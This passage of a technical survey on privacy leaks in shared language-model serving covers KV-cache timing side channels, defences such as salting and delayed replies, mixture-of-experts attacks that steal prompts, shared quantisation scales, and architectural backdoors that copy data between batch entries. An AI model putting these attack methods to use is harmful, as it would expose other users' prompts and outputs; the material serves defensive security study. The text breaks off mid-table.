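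### Why load blurs one signal and not the other

Another experiment seems to contradict these results. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured hits and misses on a vLLM server that real users were using at the time, and added artificial traffic. The main measure was the effect size

d = (mean time of misses − mean time of hits) / standard deviation.

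The effect size was 0.78 without the added traffic and 0.21 with two programs sending requests in the background. It fell further with four and eight programs, but these drops were too small to distinguish from chance. If the times followed bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would have an advantage of 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where d is the effect size and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives an advantage of about 0.30 without the added traffic and 0.08 with two programs.

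The effect size also dropped on a model split across two GPUs, from 3.42 to 0.51. Tests on SGLang were inconclusive because the server was already sharing its hardware with other work.

Abu Bakar's explanation is that cache hits still save time under added traffic, but delays vary more. The server's counters confirmed that hits continued. Bursts of traffic seem to hide the timing difference more than a steady load does, perhaps because a hit and the miss it is compared with then wait in different queues. The probability that a randomly chosen hit was faster than a randomly chosen miss was 0.65 without added traffic. It fell to 0.53 when added requests overlapped with about 61% of the measuring time, but was 0.57 when they overlapped with nearly all of it.

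The two results are compatible because the experiments measured different signals. Abu Bakar timed the probe's own reply, and Sun and Xiao also found that this signal weakens under load. For a 1,024-token text, the median times for hits and misses differed by 1 to 16 milliseconds, against a standard deviation of 43 to 91 milliseconds. Timing the reply gave an advantage of at most 0.19, while counting steps on the same engine gave at least 0.98. A busy queue delays the observer's requests on both sides of the probe together, so it hardly changes the number of steps between them. Abu Bakar did not count steps, and the two experiments used different hardware, so this explanation still needs a direct test on one live server.

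Abu Bakar warns that attacks tested on a quiet server can look more reliable than they would be in normal use. He also warns that heavy traffic is no defence, since an observer can wait for a quiet hour. Sun and Xiao's results suggest that a provider may also underestimate the leak if it measures only the probe's own delay on a busy server, because the timing of the requests behind the probe would reveal the hit.

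### What a positive reading is worth

As the earlier example of 10,000 texts showed, even a test with a high advantage can give many false positives. In general, if a share π of the candidate texts is in the cache, the test detects a share s of those, and it wrongly reports a share f of the others, then a positive reading is right with probability

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

In an analysis made after their experiments, Sun and Xiao considered an observer who answers "cached" only when the step count clearly supports it. At up to half of capacity, this observer answered "cached" in 732 of 733 trials with a cached text and in 1 of 782 trials without one. The true false-positive rate is below 0.61% with 95% confidence. The table applies that upper limit to 10,000 candidates.

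| Share of candidates in the cache | Correct positives | False positives, at most | A positive is right with probability at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,993 | 31 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 60 | 0.62 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 61 | 0.14 |

At the measured rate of 1 in 782, the last two probabilities would be 0.89 and 0.44. The test is therefore most useful to an observer who has good reason to suspect a particular text, such as a rival who has seen a draft of a contract.

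The path between the observer and the engine also affects the test's accuracy. When Sun and Xiao put an encrypting gateway in front of the engine, the false-positive rate rose to between 2.5% and 2.9%, for reasons they did not isolate. At those rates, a positive reading would be right at most 29% of the time if one candidate in 100 were in the cache, and at most 4% of the time if one in 1,000 were. Testing the same text again does not easily settle whether it was already cached, because the first probe may have left its own copy there.

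## What hiding cache hits can and cannot achieve

A provider can close the timing channel by stopping customers from reusing each other's cache entries, but it then has to repeat work. It can instead allow the reuse and try to hide it, which is meant to avoid the repeated work, but the time saved on one request usually becomes visible somewhere else.

### Salting per trust domain

Salting changes the first link in the chain of hashes that identifies cache blocks. In KVGov, a defence that Addagada proposes, a gateway derives a salt σ from the authenticated sender's identity and a secret key. The first cache key becomes

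h₀ = H(σ, tokens 0 to B−1).

Because the keys are chained, the salt also changes every later key. If A and B send the same prompt under different salts, none of their keys match. B's request can't hit A's entry even if it exists, so B learns nothing about that entry from the request's timing. Deriving the salt adds about 1.3 microseconds per request.

Larger cache blocks are not a substitute for salting. Addagada points out that nobody can feasibly guess 16 unknown tokens of free text at once, but an observer who knows the wording of a bank's form can test a particular account number with one request. Salting prevents both attacks because neither guess can produce a cache hit.

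A salt does not help with a semantic cache, because two questions with different salts are still similar in meaning. The provider has to keep a separate index for each trust domain. Where a salt is used, every layer that stores cache blocks must include it in the keys. Sun and Xiao cite a shared storage layer that dropped the salt from its keys, which made hits visible in response times again.

Salting prevents cache reuse between trust domains, and the amount of reuse lost varies greatly with the traffic. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports reuse rates between users of 9.5% in one collection of chats, 25.5% in another and 63.1% in a set of task prompts. Giving each user a separate cache lengthened the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% for a 70-billion-parameter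 one.

Finer isolation boundaries reduce throughput more. In the two workloads where isolation by account kept most of full sharing's throughput, Sun and Xiao measured only 38.1% and 43.4% of the full-sharing level when no request could reuse another's cache.

A salt hides cache hits only between the groups it separates. In one test of account isolation by Sun and Xiao, an observer in a different account from the victim could not detect hits. When the observer was in the same account, the upper limit on its advantage was 0.263 at 95% confidence, close to the 0.285 measured without any protection.

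The relay or application that can distinguish the people sharing an account therefore has to supply the boundary between them. Sun and Xiao recommend that providers accept an isolation key from that relay or application and use it in the salt.

### Sharing only what seems safe

Several defences keep a shared cache but restrict which entries other customers can reuse. SafeKV (Chu et al.) treats every new block as private at first. Pattern rules and a small language model then check the text in the background, and the main model checks the hard cases. Other users can reuse a block only after it passes. If later use looks like probing, SafeKV makes the block private again.

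*CachePrune* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) decides what to share token by token instead of block by block. It withholds tokens that a detector marks as sensitive, such as names and account numbers, and shares the rest. In one set of prompts with retrieved documents, the detector marked only 0.2% of the text.

Addagada suggests starting the salt at the block where a prompt departs from a shared template, so that the template stays common and the rest is private. For a 2,000-token template followed by 119 private tokens, the estimated time to first token is 41.2 milliseconds, compared with 32.8 if everything is cached and 149.6 if nothing is. This would keep

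(149.6 − 41.2) / (149.6 − 32.8) = 93%

of the benefit, but Addagada has not measured it, and current engines lack the necessary setting.

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) treats reuse between users as a warning sign. The system records which user created each block and allows the first hit by another user. It then flags the block and prevents later requests from other users from reusing anything beyond it.

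The table sets each design's reported result beside what Sun and Xiao found that an observer could still detect.

| Defence | Reported result | What remains detectable |
|---|---|---|
| SafeKV | Attackers fail in over 94% of observation periods on average; throughput is up to 2.66 times that of separate user caches | Any text judged insensitive |
| CachePrune | Attackers cannot directly recover marked tokens; up to 94.57% of tokens are reusable | Which documents a request retrieved |
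| KVGov with a later salt | An estimated 93% of the benefit remains | Use of a shared template |
| CacheSolidarity | Up to 70% more reuse and 30% lower latency than separate user caches | The first hit (advantage 0.98) and the flags (0.97 to 0.98) |

PrivKV-Sched sets a budget for cache reuse between tenants. According to Sun and Xiao, PrivKV-Sched acknowledges that hits within the budget may still reveal a prefix.

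Sun and Xiao inferred most of the last column from the designs, but they ran CacheSolidarity's code. The code left old flags on recycled blocks, so they fixed this before testing. In the fixed version, the flags became a second signal, because their position depended on what the victim had sent and determined how much of a later probe could hit.

CacheSolidarity also has a component that turns protection on only when response times clearly distinguish hits from misses. The public code lacks this component, so Sun and Xiao kept protection on throughout. On a busy engine, the component might turn protection off too readily, because an observer who counts steps can still detect hits when the probe's own delay is nearly the same for hits and misses.

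Defences that react to suspicious behaviour usually act too late to prevent a yes-or-no inference, because it may take only one probe. Chu and colleagues found that SafeKV's safeguard reduced the accuracy of repeated probing to chance, but only after it activated. An observer can also disguise the probes as a batch of classification jobs, each with a long document and a one-token reply. Sun and Xiao argue that a provider judging by traffic patterns would then have to block honest customers with the same pattern equally often.

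These defences still serve a narrower purpose. If the secret is a name or an account number and the detector finds it, CachePrune prevents an observer from confirming it directly through cache hits. When Wu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could infer the marked text from the unmarked text around it, the attacker recovered it exactly in only 2.2% of cases. But if the secret is that a law firm has opened a particular public document, the firm gets no protection when the detector marks nothing in that document.

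### Delaying replies

A provider can instead leave all entries shareable and delay the reply to any request that hits the cache. Gu and colleagues suggested this in their audit of commercial services. Sun and Xiao tested the idea under the ideal assumption that the reply to a hit looked exactly like the reply to a miss. The requests queued behind the hit still finished early, and timing them gave an attacker an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang.

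In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang apply such delays only to suspicious hits. The GPU runs at full speed, while a gateway holds these hits until a miss would have finished, according to a running estimate. The gateway stores its record of suspicious attempts outside the cache, so an attacker cannot erase it by flooding the cache.

Sun and Xiao replayed this rule on recorded timings, looking only at the probe's own delay. The upper limit on the advantage was 0.257 for an account's first request for a prefix, which was not delayed, and 0.029 for later, delayed requests. Delaying every hit from the start would have added 1.60 seconds to the average time to first token.

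Adding a random delay to every reply seems to avoid the need to identify cache hits. In Addagada's simulation, where hits took 5 milliseconds and misses took 50, random noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds cut the success of the PromptPeek attack from 100% to 0.3%. The noise did not help against another attack that tested for membership directly. When Sun and Xiao added the same noise to replies from a real engine, observers who timed the queue still had an advantage of about 0.99 for texts of 1,024 tokens or more.

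The noise has to be much larger because an observer can compare many replies. Suppose each reply gets an independent, exponentially distributed delay with mean μ. The observer places n listeners in the step before the probe's and n in the step after, and a hit brings the second group forward by s. The earliest of n such delays has a mean of only μ/n, so the observer compares the earliest reply in each group. Sun and Xiao prove that the resulting advantage is at least

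1 − e^(−ns/2μ).

A 1,024-token cache hit on the L40S card shifts the listeners' timing earlier by about 69 milliseconds. With eight listeners in each group, an average delay of half a second still leaves an advantage of at least 0.42. Lowering that bound to 0.1 requires an average delay of about 2.6 seconds, 38 times the shift. An observer who only averaged the replies could be stopped with shorter delays, but these still had to be 9 to 16 times the shift, so every customer would wait far longer than the hit had saved.

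### Why a visible benefit is a signal

These failures have a common cause. Customers can observe the benefit of a cached text as a faster reply, a lower bill or a shorter queue. If that benefit depends on what someone else sent, it reveals something about what that person sent.

Sun and Xiao turn this argument into a limit on how much a customer can gain. Suppose customer B uses a text x that k other accounts have also sent, and the service's one-shot advantage is at most ε. The proof changes the other accounts' requests one account at a time:

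1. In the original world, all k accounts have sent x.
2. Fresh text of the same length replaces x in the first account's requests. B's view changes by at most ε in total variation, because otherwise B could act as an observer and detect the replacement with an advantage above ε.
3. The same replacement in each of the remaining accounts changes B's view by at most ε each time.
4. After k replacements, nobody else has sent x, so B can't gain from another account's copy. The total change in B's view is at most kε.

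Now take any measure of B's service that stays within a range of size R, such as waiting time up to a timeout. Its average can differ between the first and last worlds by at most

R × kε.

For example, suppose the timeout is 1 second, three other accounts hold the text, and ε = 0.01. B's average wait can fall by at most 1 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 seconds. A 4,096-token hit saves about 0.3 seconds of computation on an L40S, so B can get at most a tenth of that saving. B could get all of it only if ε were at least 0.1. If ε is zero, B's average wait does not fall at all, however many accounts hold the text.

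The limit loosens as more accounts hold the text. With 1,000 holders and ε = 0.01, the limit is 10 seconds. That is more than the whole range, so it no longer restricts B's gain. This fits the earlier example of a public template that many customers use.

The theorem applies to customers within the observer's rate budget and requires the other accounts to meet the conditions in (β, ε)-security. It is still unknown whether a provider could give the benefit to high-volume customers while hiding it from everyone else.

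Predictive mitigation releases replies on a predicted schedule. Sun and Xiao replayed a version with unusually good predictions on records from an idle engine. It kept the advantage below 0.1 for 1,024- and 4,096-token texts, but replies to hits arrived on average 10 to 12 milliseconds later than with salting, so customers lost the benefit of sharing.

### Zero leakage and the price of padding

The provider can still save computation with zero leakage if customers never see the saving. Sun and Xiao describe doing this with a lockstep replica, a simulated copy of the scheduler that runs alongside the real engine.

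The replica receives the same requests but treats every cross-tenant hit as a miss. It sets each step's duration in advance, long enough to process the full batch. The real engine runs the same batch but skips computation for tokens it can take from other accounts' cache entries. It then waits until the replica's step ends before releasing any output or starting the next step. Admissions, errors, usage counts and bills also follow the replica. The schedule never depends on whether another account's text was in the cache, so nobody can infer this from the timing.

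The proof of zero leakage requires several things:

- The service runs on one engine, and every real step finishes within its allotted time.
- The engine releases outputs at exactly the scheduled moments.
- Each reply depends only on its own request and random seed, which requires batch-invariant kernels.
- The victim meets the conditions in (β, ε)-security.

Exact timing is difficult in practice because a hit leaves the GPU idle, which may make later steps run faster. In a small test with typical matrix calculations, Sun and Xiao could still distinguish hits with an advantage of 0.55 when they allowed 2% extra time per step. A 5% margin hid the difference in one run, but a repeat run leaked it at some margins because the release timer was off by about 10 microseconds on average. Idle time saves energy only if the provider fixes the chip's clock speed.

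The extra time, called padding, is hard to avoid because the provider does not know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken. Pausing only after real hits would reveal them, so the provider has to pad every step that might contain a cross-tenant hit, even if it contains none. The total padding grows for as long as the engine stays busy, while each hit saves time only once.

Suppose a full step lasts 156 milliseconds and the provider can predict its duration to within 0.77%, or 1.2 milliseconds. A 1,024-token cache hit saves 68 milliseconds. If every step might contain a hit, padding each one by 1.2 milliseconds cancels the saving from one hit after 57 steps, or about 9 seconds. Sun and Xiao calculate that this takes 0.4 to 50 seconds for hits of this length, depending on how precise the predictions are, and 2 to 230 seconds for 4,096-token hits. More hits increase the total saving,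 but the provider can use that idle time only in ways that never delay a reply.

This lower limit on the overhead holds when the engine has a constant backlog of prefill work and the method only pauses work or holds back replies. The theorem does not cover methods that reorder requests. The overhead is lower if the provider can time steps exactly or if the same kinds of step recur often enough to measure.

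### The miss twin

*Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, December 2026) avoids most of this overhead by hiding less. When a request hits the cache, it hides the hit in that request's timing but lets other requests benefit from the saved work. All requests share one cache, but each is its own trust domain unless it opts into a shared group.

For every request, the system determines when a hypothetical copy, called the miss twin, would have finished if it could reuse only its own group's cache entries. The twin arrives at the same time as the real request, and everything else in the service stays the same. If another group's cache entry makes the real request finish earlier, the gateway holds the reply until the twin would have finished. Usage counts and bills are also based on the twin, so customers get no discount for hidden hits.

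In a cluster, the system must first determine which engine the twin would have run on, because without the hidden hit the router might have chosen another engine with a different queue. Isonomy finds the twin's engine by applying the routing rule without the hidden cache entries. The real request can still run on the engine that holds the prefix.

Sun and Xiao also tested timing the twin on the real request's engine instead, while a second, nearly idle engine repeatedly rejoined the cluster. The upper limit on the observer's advantage was 0.433, compared with 0.074 when the system placed the twin correctly.

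#### Predicting when the twin would finish

In its prediction mode, Isonomy reconstructs the steps the twin would have occupied and estimates their durations. These estimates have errors, so the gateway releases a reply only once it is ready and a gate has opened at a random time.

Let F(r) be the probability that a miss is ready no later than r after its predicted time. The gate opens by r with probability

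G(r) = ε / (1 − F(r)),

for r from the median of F to its 1 − ε quantile. If hits are always ready before the gate can open, a hit leaves by r with probability G(r). A miss must also be ready, so it leaves by r with probability F(r)G(r). The difference is

G(r) − F(r)G(r) = (1 − F(r))G(r) = ε

throughout the range. Because this difference is constant, hits and misses are equally likely to leave in any interval inside the range. They differ only at its ends, so the total variation distance is ε. Sun and Xiao set ε to 0.01. The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of F and on hits being ready in time, and short hits may not be.

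Setting a separate target response time for each request keeps the added delays short. In one workload, the gateway delayed cache hits by an average of 340 milliseconds and misses by 19. A single target for all requests would have had to be 4.5 seconds to hide the hits.

#### Running the twin's work

The execution mode creates a virtual request that reserves the space a cache hit would have left empty in the engine's steps. Other waiting requests use that space for their own work, and dummy tokens fill the rest. The gateway releases the original reply when the virtual request finishes, so this mode does not need to predict the release time.

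This follows the twin's timing closely but wastes much of the saving, because the scheduler often cannot find a waiting request of the right shape. In one workload, 39% of computed tokens were dummy tokens. When Sun and Xiao treated each conversation as one trust domain, that share fell to 4% and throughput matched that of full sharing.

The table shows throughput at full load on two engines, as a percentage of full sharing's throughput.

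| Method | Mostly reuse within accounts | More reuse between accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Isonomy, prediction mode | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Isolation by account | 94.5 | 80.2 |
| Isonomy, execution mode | 48.0 | 51.8 |
| No reuse | 38.1 | 43.4 |

The prediction mode has stricter boundaries than isolation by account, but it performs better because it still uses cache hits between accounts. It added at most 0.25 seconds to the 90th-percentile time to first token.

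When Sun and Xiao timed the probe itself, they estimated an advantage of at most 0.07 in either mode, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. The highest estimate, 0.068 for 16,384-token hits on eight engines, came from only 229 probes of each kind, so its 95% upper limit was 0.175. For 7,168-token hits, which were tested with thousands of probes, no upper limit exceeded 0.045.

### Load visibility

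Delaying a reply that hit the cache does not protect the requests queued behind it, as the queue attack showed. Isonomy is therefore suitable only for services where customers cannot detect work done for others. Sun and Xiao use the term "load visibility" for the extent to which customers can detect this work.

Let O₀ be what an observer sees of its other requests if the probe is absent. Let O_h be what it sees if the probe hits, and O_m if it misses. The load visibilities are

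Λ_h = TV(O_h, O₀) and Λ_m = TV(O_m, O₀).

Going from a hit to a miss by way of the world without the probe changes the observations by at most the sum of the two distances, so

TV(O_h, O_m) ≤ Λ_h + Λ_m.

If an attacker can barely detect the probe's presence from other requests, those requests also give the attacker little information about whether it hit the cache. A provider can therefore measure this risk before enabling any sharing.

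Sun and Xiao tested small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In each trial, one request carried either a new prompt of roughly 100,000 tokens or more, or a 64-token prompt. They sent short "listener" requests a few milliseconds before and after it to detect its effect. They used the long prompt's own delay to check that it had created enough work to measure.

| Service | Advantage from the request's own delay | Advantage from a listener sent after it | 95% upper limit for the listener |
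|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.997 | −0.004 | 0.019 |
| OpenAI | 0.793 | −0.010 | 0.037 |
| Gemini | 0.992 | −0.010 | 0.035 |

The listeners did no better than chance. If a long new prompt is at least as visible as a probe, then each load visibility is at most 0.037, and a single listener can distinguish a hit from a miss with an advantage of at most 0.074.

### Why the two results agree

*Where the Savings Go* proves that if cache hits are perfectly hidden, customers gain nothing from each other's texts, yet *Isonomy* keeps 98% of the throughput of full sharing. The results are compatible because the two papers set different requirements.

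The benefit theorem uses a definition that covers everything an observer sees on every workload, including an idle engine. On an idle engine, requests behind a hidden hit would still finish early under Isonomy's prediction mode, so the system does not satisfy that definition for small ε. Isonomy limits what the probe's own timing reveals and relies on a measured property of the service for the rest.

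Customers benefit from the saving because it lightens the service's load. On a large service, a single hit may shorten another customer's wait by too little to detect, but thousands of hits together shorten everyone's wait. The benefit theorem allows this. If 1,000 accounts share content and each one's texts may change B's view by up to 0.001, the total can reach 1, at which point the theorem sets no limit on B's gain.

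On a private cluster with a few engines, however, a single cache hit can noticeably change the queue. Isonomy would then have the same weakness as earlier defences that delayed only the hit.

### What the load tests leave open

The commercial tests cover only the routes and times that Sun and Xiao tried. They could not choose which machines handled their requests, so the listeners may rarely have shared an engine with the long prompt. An observer who found a way to reach the same engine might detect more.

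They partly addressed this by giving all the requests a common cached prefix. OpenAI's documentation indicates that such requests go to a machine holding that prefix. The listeners again showed no clear effect, but with only 196 trials the upper limit for OpenAI was 0.138. Doubling that limit, as the theorem requires, gives 0.276, which is too high to rule out a useful signal.

The limit of 0.074 applies to a single listener's timing, and several listeners together may reveal more than one alone. A comparison using the median of 16 listeners also showed no significant difference, but it could miss a pattern that leaves the median unchanged.

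The tests of Isonomy itself mostly timed the probe. For the execution mode, Sun and Xiao also sent bait requests designed to fill the places left by a hit. The estimated advantage from these requests was at most 0.027. Neither test covers an observer who counts steps on an engine where load is visible.

Most experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model on at most eight real engines, and larger clusters were only emulated or simulated. Mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different parts of the network, needed changes because a step's duration depends on its content. The execution mode leaked with an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87 at light load without these changes, and the estimated advantage was at most 0.034 with them. The design does not cover engines that run prefill and decode together, differences in the generated text, or physical effects such as heat.

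A provider considering Isonomy would need to test whether listeners can detect load on its own routes, including during quiet hours and with requests deliberately placed on the same engine. If they can, delaying cache hits is not enough on its own, and salting per trust domain remains the safer choice.

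## When one tenant's request changes another's answer

Customers who share a batch can affect the content of each other's answers as well as their timing. Attention masks stop one customer's request from reading another's tokens. But a request can still change another's answer through experts that accept a limited number of tokens, scaling factors computed over the whole batch, and sums whose order depends on the batch's size.

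### Experts with limited capacity

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A router gives expert i a weight gᵢ(z) for token z and sets all but the k largest weights to zero. The layer's output is

Σᵢ gᵢ(z)eᵢ(z),

where eᵢ(z) is the output of expert i. Mixtral-8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion parameters but uses only 12.9 billion for each token.

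If most tokens choose the same expert, the hardware for the others stands idle. Some implementations therefore cap the number of tokens that each expert accepts at

kCN / n, rounded to a whole number,

where N is the number of tokens in the batch, n is the number of experts and C is a slack factor. In many designs, a token that finds its expert full skips that expert, and its representation passes unchanged to the next layer.

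Suppose A and B each send two tokens to a layer with two experts, k = 1 and C = 1. Each expert then accepts 1 × 1 × 4 / 2 = 2 tokens. Both of B's tokens prefer expert 1, and the router handles A's tokens first.

| A's text | A's tokens use | B's tokens use |
|---|---|---|
| Both tokens prefer expert 1 | Expert 1, which is now full | No expert |
| Both tokens prefer expert 2 | Expert 2 | Expert 1 |

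A's request has the same length in both rows, so this influence depends on what A wrote and not just on how much.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, first demonstrated an attack in which some requests in a batch change the model's answer to another. They put the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=" in a batch with seven other requests. The model's most likely next token was "2", with a probability of 25.9%. An automated search then changed the other requests until they displaced one of the prompt's tokens from an expert, and "1" became the most likely answer.

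The attacker in this test controlled every other request and always placed the victim last. Mixtral has no capacity limit by default, so Hayes and colleagues set one at 38 tokens for a batch of 96. The attack failed when they raised the limit to half the batch or put the victim first.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, showed that limited expert capacity can also reveal a prompt. They studied expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks the highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch. If two tokens tie for an expert's last place, their order in the batch decides which one it takes. A guess that matches the victim's text produces such a tie, so the attacker's output depends on the order. They used this to recover 996 of 1,000 common English words, spelled letter by letter, with about 100 queries per letter.

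The attacker needs a local copy of the model, control over positions in the batch, and repeated batches that contain the same victim's prompt. Yona and colleagues tested the attack on only the first two layers of Mixtral, after changing the model to expert-choice routing and rounding the router weights to make ties more common.

### How current models route tokens

According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), most language models still let each token choose its experts because expert-choice routing, which selects tokens across a batch, is poorly suited to token-by-token generation. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) uses token choice without dropping any tokens, partly because expert choice can leave some tokens with no expert.

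Capacity limits are harder to rule out. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists capacity dropping among the methods that production routers commonly use, but does not name a service that uses it. There is some direct evidence for open engines. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B in the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang and changed the other requests in the batch. The output stayed bit-for-bit identical, which would be unlikely if requests were displacing each other's tokens.

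Newer efficiency methods may reintroduce the problem. *XShare* (2026) proposes adding up the router's scores over all tokens in a batch, keeping only the experts with the highest totals, and making each token choose among those. If the router gives experts 1 and 2 high scores for A's many tokens, B's single token may lose access to expert 3 even though expert 3 has room. A provider that adopts such a method would need to restrict each batch to one trust domain or accept that customers can influence each other's answers.

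### A scale shared by the whole batch

Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. An engine can quantise a model's weights in advance, but the activations, which are the intermediate results for each token, depend on the input. Dynamic quantisation therefore computes their scale while the model runs. For 8-bit integers, the scale is

α = (largest activation − smallest activation) / 255,

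and the engine rounds each activation to a whole number of steps of size α.

If the engine takes the largest and smallest values from the entire batch, A's activations help set the precision of B's. Suppose the smallest activation is 0 and one of B's is 1.234. If the largest in the batch is 2.55, then α = 0.01 and the engine rounds B's value to 1.23. If A's request contains an activation of 25.5, then α = 0.1 and the engine rounds B's value to 1.2, which later layers then use.

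*Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) identifies shared scales of this kind in four widely used frameworks. They were the default in vLLM's online mode for 8-bit floating-point numbers and in the dynamic quantisation tools of ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, and SGLang offered them as an option. Using a separate scale for each token removes the leak, and most language-model engines already do this for 8-bit integers because it is more accurate and can be faster on modern GPUs.

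Foerster and colleagues tested how much a shared scale reveals by putting a secret text and an attacker's request in a batch of two. The attacker saw only the log-probability of its own most likely token, but recovered 99.6% to 100% of the secret tokens in the runs that finished within four hours. With two general-purpose models, this took about 1,000 to 1,300 trials per token.

The largest of these models had only 135 million parameters, and a real service would add much more noise. When the researchers sent one prompt to a commercial route 20 times at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely token, the log-probabilities still varied. The experiment therefore shows that the scale carries information about another user's text, but not that an outsider could read it from a busy service.

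### Tracing data through a model

An adversary can also deliberately make a model mix users' data. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) considers an adversary who can alter a model's architecture before deployment, such as a third party who converts a public model to another format. The altered model behaves normally until a request contains a secret trigger. It then copies data between positions in the batch, so the adversary can receive another user's output or replace it. Attacks on a particular person are difficult because the adversary does not choose who shares the batch.

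To detect such changes, Küchler and colleagues built a checker that reads the model's computation graph, the list of operations that turns inputs into outputs. It gives each user a number and attaches to every value a pair consisting of the lowest and highest user numbers that could have affected it. If an operation combines values with the labels (a, b) and (c, d), the result gets the label

(min(a, c), max(b, d)).

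Constants such as weights have the neutral label (+∞, −∞), which leaves any label it is combined with unchanged. The quantisation example works out as follows, with A as user 1 and B as user 2.

| Value | Label |
|---|---|
| B's activation multiplied by a weight | (2, 2) |
| Sum of several of B's activations | (2, 2) |
| Largest activation in the batch | (1, 2) |
| B's activation after rounding with the shared scale | (1, 2) |

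Later operations can only lower the first number or raise the second, so a value labelled (1, 2) can never go back to (2, 2). If all of B's outputs end with the label (2, 2), no data from A has reached them, which proves noninterference between the two batch entries. Two numbers per value are enough because the checker only has to distinguish one user from several. It flags a model whenever data could mix, even if the effect would be hard to exploit.

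The researchers took 1,680 model files from 519 public repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. They proved 361 free of leaks between batch entries and found unintended leaks in 269, all caused by an operation that computes one quantisation scale for the whole batch. The analysis gave neither result for the other 1,050 files. Even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check.

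Each proof holds for one fixed set of input sizes, so an operator would have to check every size it deploys. It also assumes that:

- the server batches and routes requests correctly;
- the compiler translates the graph faithfully;
- a user's position in the batch reveals nothing about the input;
- the software that stores the KV cache does not leak;
- the sizes of inputs and outputs are not secret.

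The graph also does not specify the order in which a chip adds B's numbers, so a model can pass this check and still give B a different answer when the batch changes.

### Sums whose order depends on the batch

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the size of a batch can change that order. If a GPU has only one row of numbers to add, it may split the row between two processors to keep both busy. With four rows, it can give each processor whole rows instead.

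Suppose the GPU keeps three significant digits and B's row is 100, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4. Alone in the batch, B gets

(100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

With three more requests in the batch, one processor adds B's row from left to right. The running total rounds back to 100 at each step, so the result is 100. A model performs many such sums for every token, and the software routines that carry them out, called kernels, add the numbers in an order that depends on the batch size.

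These differences are usually too small to change which token the model picks. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a small difference can reverse their ranking, and the model then builds the rest of the answer on a different token. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, compared answers produced alone with answers produced under normal batching. The answers often matched for hundreds of tokens, then diverged quickly after the first difference.

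Xin and colleagues measured the effect on 1,319 school mathematics problems by running SGLang at three levels of load. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 484 and 16.

### What batch invariance requires

Let x be a prompt, s its sampling seed (the number that fixes the random choices) and c the complete configuration, which includes the weights, software and hardware. Let b be everything else about the batch, such as the other requests, the position of this request and the part of its prompt already in the cache. In a definition based on that of Xin and colleagues, the output F is batch-invariant if

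F(x, s; c; b) = F(x, s; c; b′) for all b and b′.

This is noninterference for the content of one answer. If the service draws each seed independently of other customers' requests, the distribution of answers is also the same in both worlds.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) states the requirement for a whole engine. The record for a request contains each token it receives, together with the model's raw scores for all possible tokens. If two requests have the same prompt and sampler state, their records must match bit for bit as far as both have progressed. This must hold however the prompt is split into chunks and however cached text is reused. The rule does not require correct answers, since an engine that always returned the same token with scores of zero would satisfy it.

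### Ways to achieve it

Thinking Machines Lab introduced kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. vLLM and SGLang now offer modes based on this idea. These modes are slow because the fastest order for one request is rarely the fastest for many. In a test by Gond and colleagues, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second for 11 requests in its normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a reproducible answer, all had to use the slower kernels, and total throughput fell to about 415 tokens per second.

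An alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens with the normal fast kernels, then recomputes them in groups of fixed size so that the order of addition is consistent. If a token differs, the engine discards it and everything after it, and customers receive only tokens that pass this check. Requests that do not need reproducible answers skip the check. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

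CoRun keeps the size of the batch fixed instead. Most fast kernels treat every position in a batch of a given size alike, a property called position invariance. If P rearranges a batch X of n requests, then

Fₙ(PX) = PFₙ(X).

CoRun processes each prompt separately and pads every decode batch to the maximum number of requests, so only the few operations that are not position-invariant need special treatment. With 32 requests, one decode step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun.

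Detent builds on the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the engine chooses between them based on batch size. Detent analyses the code that makes this choice and fixes the smallest set of values that blocks every path by which the batch can affect it. For one attention kernel in the Llama model, fixing three values was enough.

Vosti adds a machine-checked proof for its own engine. The proof shows that every stored key and value equals what the model would compute from the same preceding text without a cache. It also shows that the selected kernels perform the same operations on a token in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. Induction over the engine's steps then shows that identical requests receive identical outputs. The proof assumes that the compiler, the GPU and some of the verification software are correct.

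The table gives each method's reported cost. The figures come from different models and baselines, so they do not give a strict ranking.

| Method | Reported performance | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per output token | Outputs still varied on some models |
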